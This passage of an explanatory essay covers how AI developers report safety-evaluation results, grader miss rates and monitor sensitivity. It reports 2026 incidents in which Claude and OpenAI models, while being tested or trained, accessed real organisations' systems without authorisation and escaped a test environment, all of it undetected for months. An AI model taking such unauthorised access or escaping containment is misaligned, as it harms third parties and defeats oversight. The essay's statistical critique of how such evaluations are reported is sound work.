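In a separate check, clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o on mental health (n = 677), 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide (n = 630) and 42% fewer on emotional reliance (n = 507). The results include sample sizes but not counts of undesired responses, so readers cannot calculate either model's failure rate.

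Automated graders found that the updated model complied with OpenAI's guidelines in 91% to 97% of difficult conversations, based on a separate set of more than 1,000 for each subject. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on these deliberately hard tests do not represent ordinary traffic. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Because their disagreements are far more common than the 3% to 9% of failures the graders found, a measured miss rate for the graders would depend heavily on which clinicians supplied the labels.

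### An audit of nine documents

Kaur reviewed nine older documents published between 2023 and 2025 (two from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, two from Google and two from Meta). Across all nine, only one result included both the exact numerator and the exact denominator of a harm rate, and none included the correlation between outputs. She describes the review as preliminary, and it does not cover the GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 card.

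Her main example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives an interval from 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so those four prompts could account for 4 to 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The card doesn't include enough information to narrow this range. Any harmful responses the judge missed would raise all of these figures.

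Kaur's reporting template would supply the missing counts. For each category of harm, developers would report the exact numbers of trials and harmful results, what counts as one trial, and the number of responses per prompt. The template has a field for the rate at which the whole procedure finds harm in a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, but no field for the judge's sensitivity. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate.

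The positive-control rate combines how often the prompts work with how often the judge catches the resulting failures. A rate of 45% could come from prompts that work 90% of the time and a judge that catches half of the failures, or from prompts that work half the time and a judge that catches 90%. Readers can weigh a clean result without separating the two, as long as the tested model would fail in the same way as the control.

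That condition is doubtful when one trial is a whole campaign of attacks. Suppose a campaign against the control produces ten harmful answers, and the judge catches each one independently with probability 0.3. The judge will flag at least one of them 97% of the time. If a campaign against a safer model produces only one harmful answer, the same judge will flag it 30% of the time. The positive-control rate can therefore be high even when the judge misses most harmful answers, and a separate field for the judge's sensitivity would show this.

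### When a better judge makes a harm testable

Kaur argues that, with a limited number of prompts, detection sensitivity is the "only lever" that can bring a rare harm within reach of a test. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, she puts the boundary at a harm rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. For any rate above the boundary, a clean result at least halves the odds that the model has that rate rather than one half as high. For lower rates, a clean result reduces those odds by less than half.

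Her formula uses the failure rate under the scoring rule, which is s·p if the judge raises no false flags. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2 in 100,000. If the judge catches half of the failures, the rate under the rule is 1 in 100,000, which is below the boundary. If it catches 80%, the rate is 1.6 in 100,000, and the same 100,000 prompts are enough. A clean result is stronger evidence with the better judge, even though the model is equally safe in both cases.

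Catching more failures can raise the measured rate only as far as the true rate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, even a perfect judge leaves the measured rate below the boundary. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers raises the rate by widening the definition of harm, so a clean result then applies to the wider category. Flagging harmless answers would also raise the rate, but it would give almost no evidence of safety because safe and unsafe models would be flagged alike.

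That "only" also assumes a fixed set of prompts. Later in the same paper, Kaur shows that attacks which often succeed against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones can cross the boundary with far fewer trials. Testers can therefore improve the prompts as well as the judge.

### Failures found months later

In two cases from 2026, developers learned of serious failures only when they reviewed old records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

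On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic began reviewing its past tests on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic writes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. In the transcripts of all four runs that affected one of the organisations, the model's written reasoning showed that it had eventually recognised the target as real. The two organisations Anthropic had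 been able to reach had not noticed anything either.

If someone had counted zero failures in those 141,006 runs before the review, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.0021% on the failure rate. The six runs that the review found make up 0.0043%, twice that bound. (Four of the six came from the same test scenario, so they are not independent.) A random audit of 3,000 transcripts would have had a 12% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000. The review found them because it looked for one specific sign, access to the internet. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many such runs its search could have missed, so six is a minimum.

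OpenAI's case was similar. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June, during internal training and evaluation. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the statement. The model that accessed a portal for Medicare statistics was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began checking earlier activity for other affected organisations, and in mid-August it found activity on four Australian sites. It found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

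The access began on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI says it learned of the access in the August review, so any monitoring it had in June did not alert its staff. The government's own systems had not caught it either. The prime minister said the investigation would examine why, Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. It is unclear whether the monitor described in the GPT-5.5 card, published two months before the access, covered these runs.

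At least in Anthropic's case, no monitoring was running that would have looked for these failures, so no grader had read them and passed them as harmless. A record made without such monitoring has a sensitivity of zero for that kind of failure, and no number of runs gives an upper bound on its rate. Both companies began searching only after a different incident had shown them what to look for.

### Whether developers should publish miss rates

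The strongest reason to publish grader error rates is that failure rates are hard to compare without them. Suppose two developers each report that 0.05% of outputs are harmful, after removing false flags. If one grader catches 90% of failures and the other 50%, the true rates are 0.056% and 0.10%. Without published error rates, developers also have a reason to keep poor graders, since a developer that improves its grader will report more failures and look worse than a competitor that does not.

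Publication would also let readers calculate a valid upper bound on the failure rate after a count of zero. Kaur maintains that laboratories already have everything they need to report proper confidence bounds. They do have the counts and denominators, and sometimes a measured sensitivity, as OpenAI had for its deception monitor. But a developer that has not checked its grader would first need to measure its sensitivity, which takes many careful readings when failures are rare. A smaller check can still be worthwhile. OpenAI's 21 clear transcripts were enough to make a very low sensitivity to failures of that kind unlikely.

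Developers can reasonably worry that publishing a miss rate for each type of harm would show attackers which requests are least likely to be caught. This justifies withholding some details, but it is a weak reason to withhold an overall figure. The GPT-5.5 card discloses that recall at severity 3 falls below half for categories missing from the monitor's instructions, without naming a category that the monitor handles badly. Developers could also give the detailed figures to an outside evaluator. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold test prompts under controlled access, and they could do the same with labelled failures for checking graders.

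Delayed publication is another possibility, but it needs a deadline. OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment has a "Slow Track" for cases that affect third parties, which calls for an initial notice as soon as possible. Tom's Hardware points out that the first six reports, published on 16 September, did not appear to mention the Australian case, which OpenAI had known about since August.

The hardest objection to answer is that miss rates are unstable. WildGuard's miss rate differed greatly between two academic tests, and the GPT-5.5 monitor's recall ranged from 97.6% to below 50%, depending on the cases. If OpenAI had published only the 97.6% figure, readers could reasonably have trusted the monitor too much. Graders also change over time, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements of sensitive conversations may not be directly comparable to past ones.

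But the published failure rate depends on the same unstable sensitivity. A developer that cannot estimate its grader's sensitivity to within a factor of two cannot estimate its model's failure rate that precisely either, and leaving out the miss rate hides this uncertainty. Publishing a range would be more honest than publishing a single figure. A developer could report the grader's sensitivity on clear failures, borderline failures and unlisted kinds of failure, along with the number of known failures used to calculate each figure and the version of the grader it tested. OpenAI has already published most of this for one monitor.
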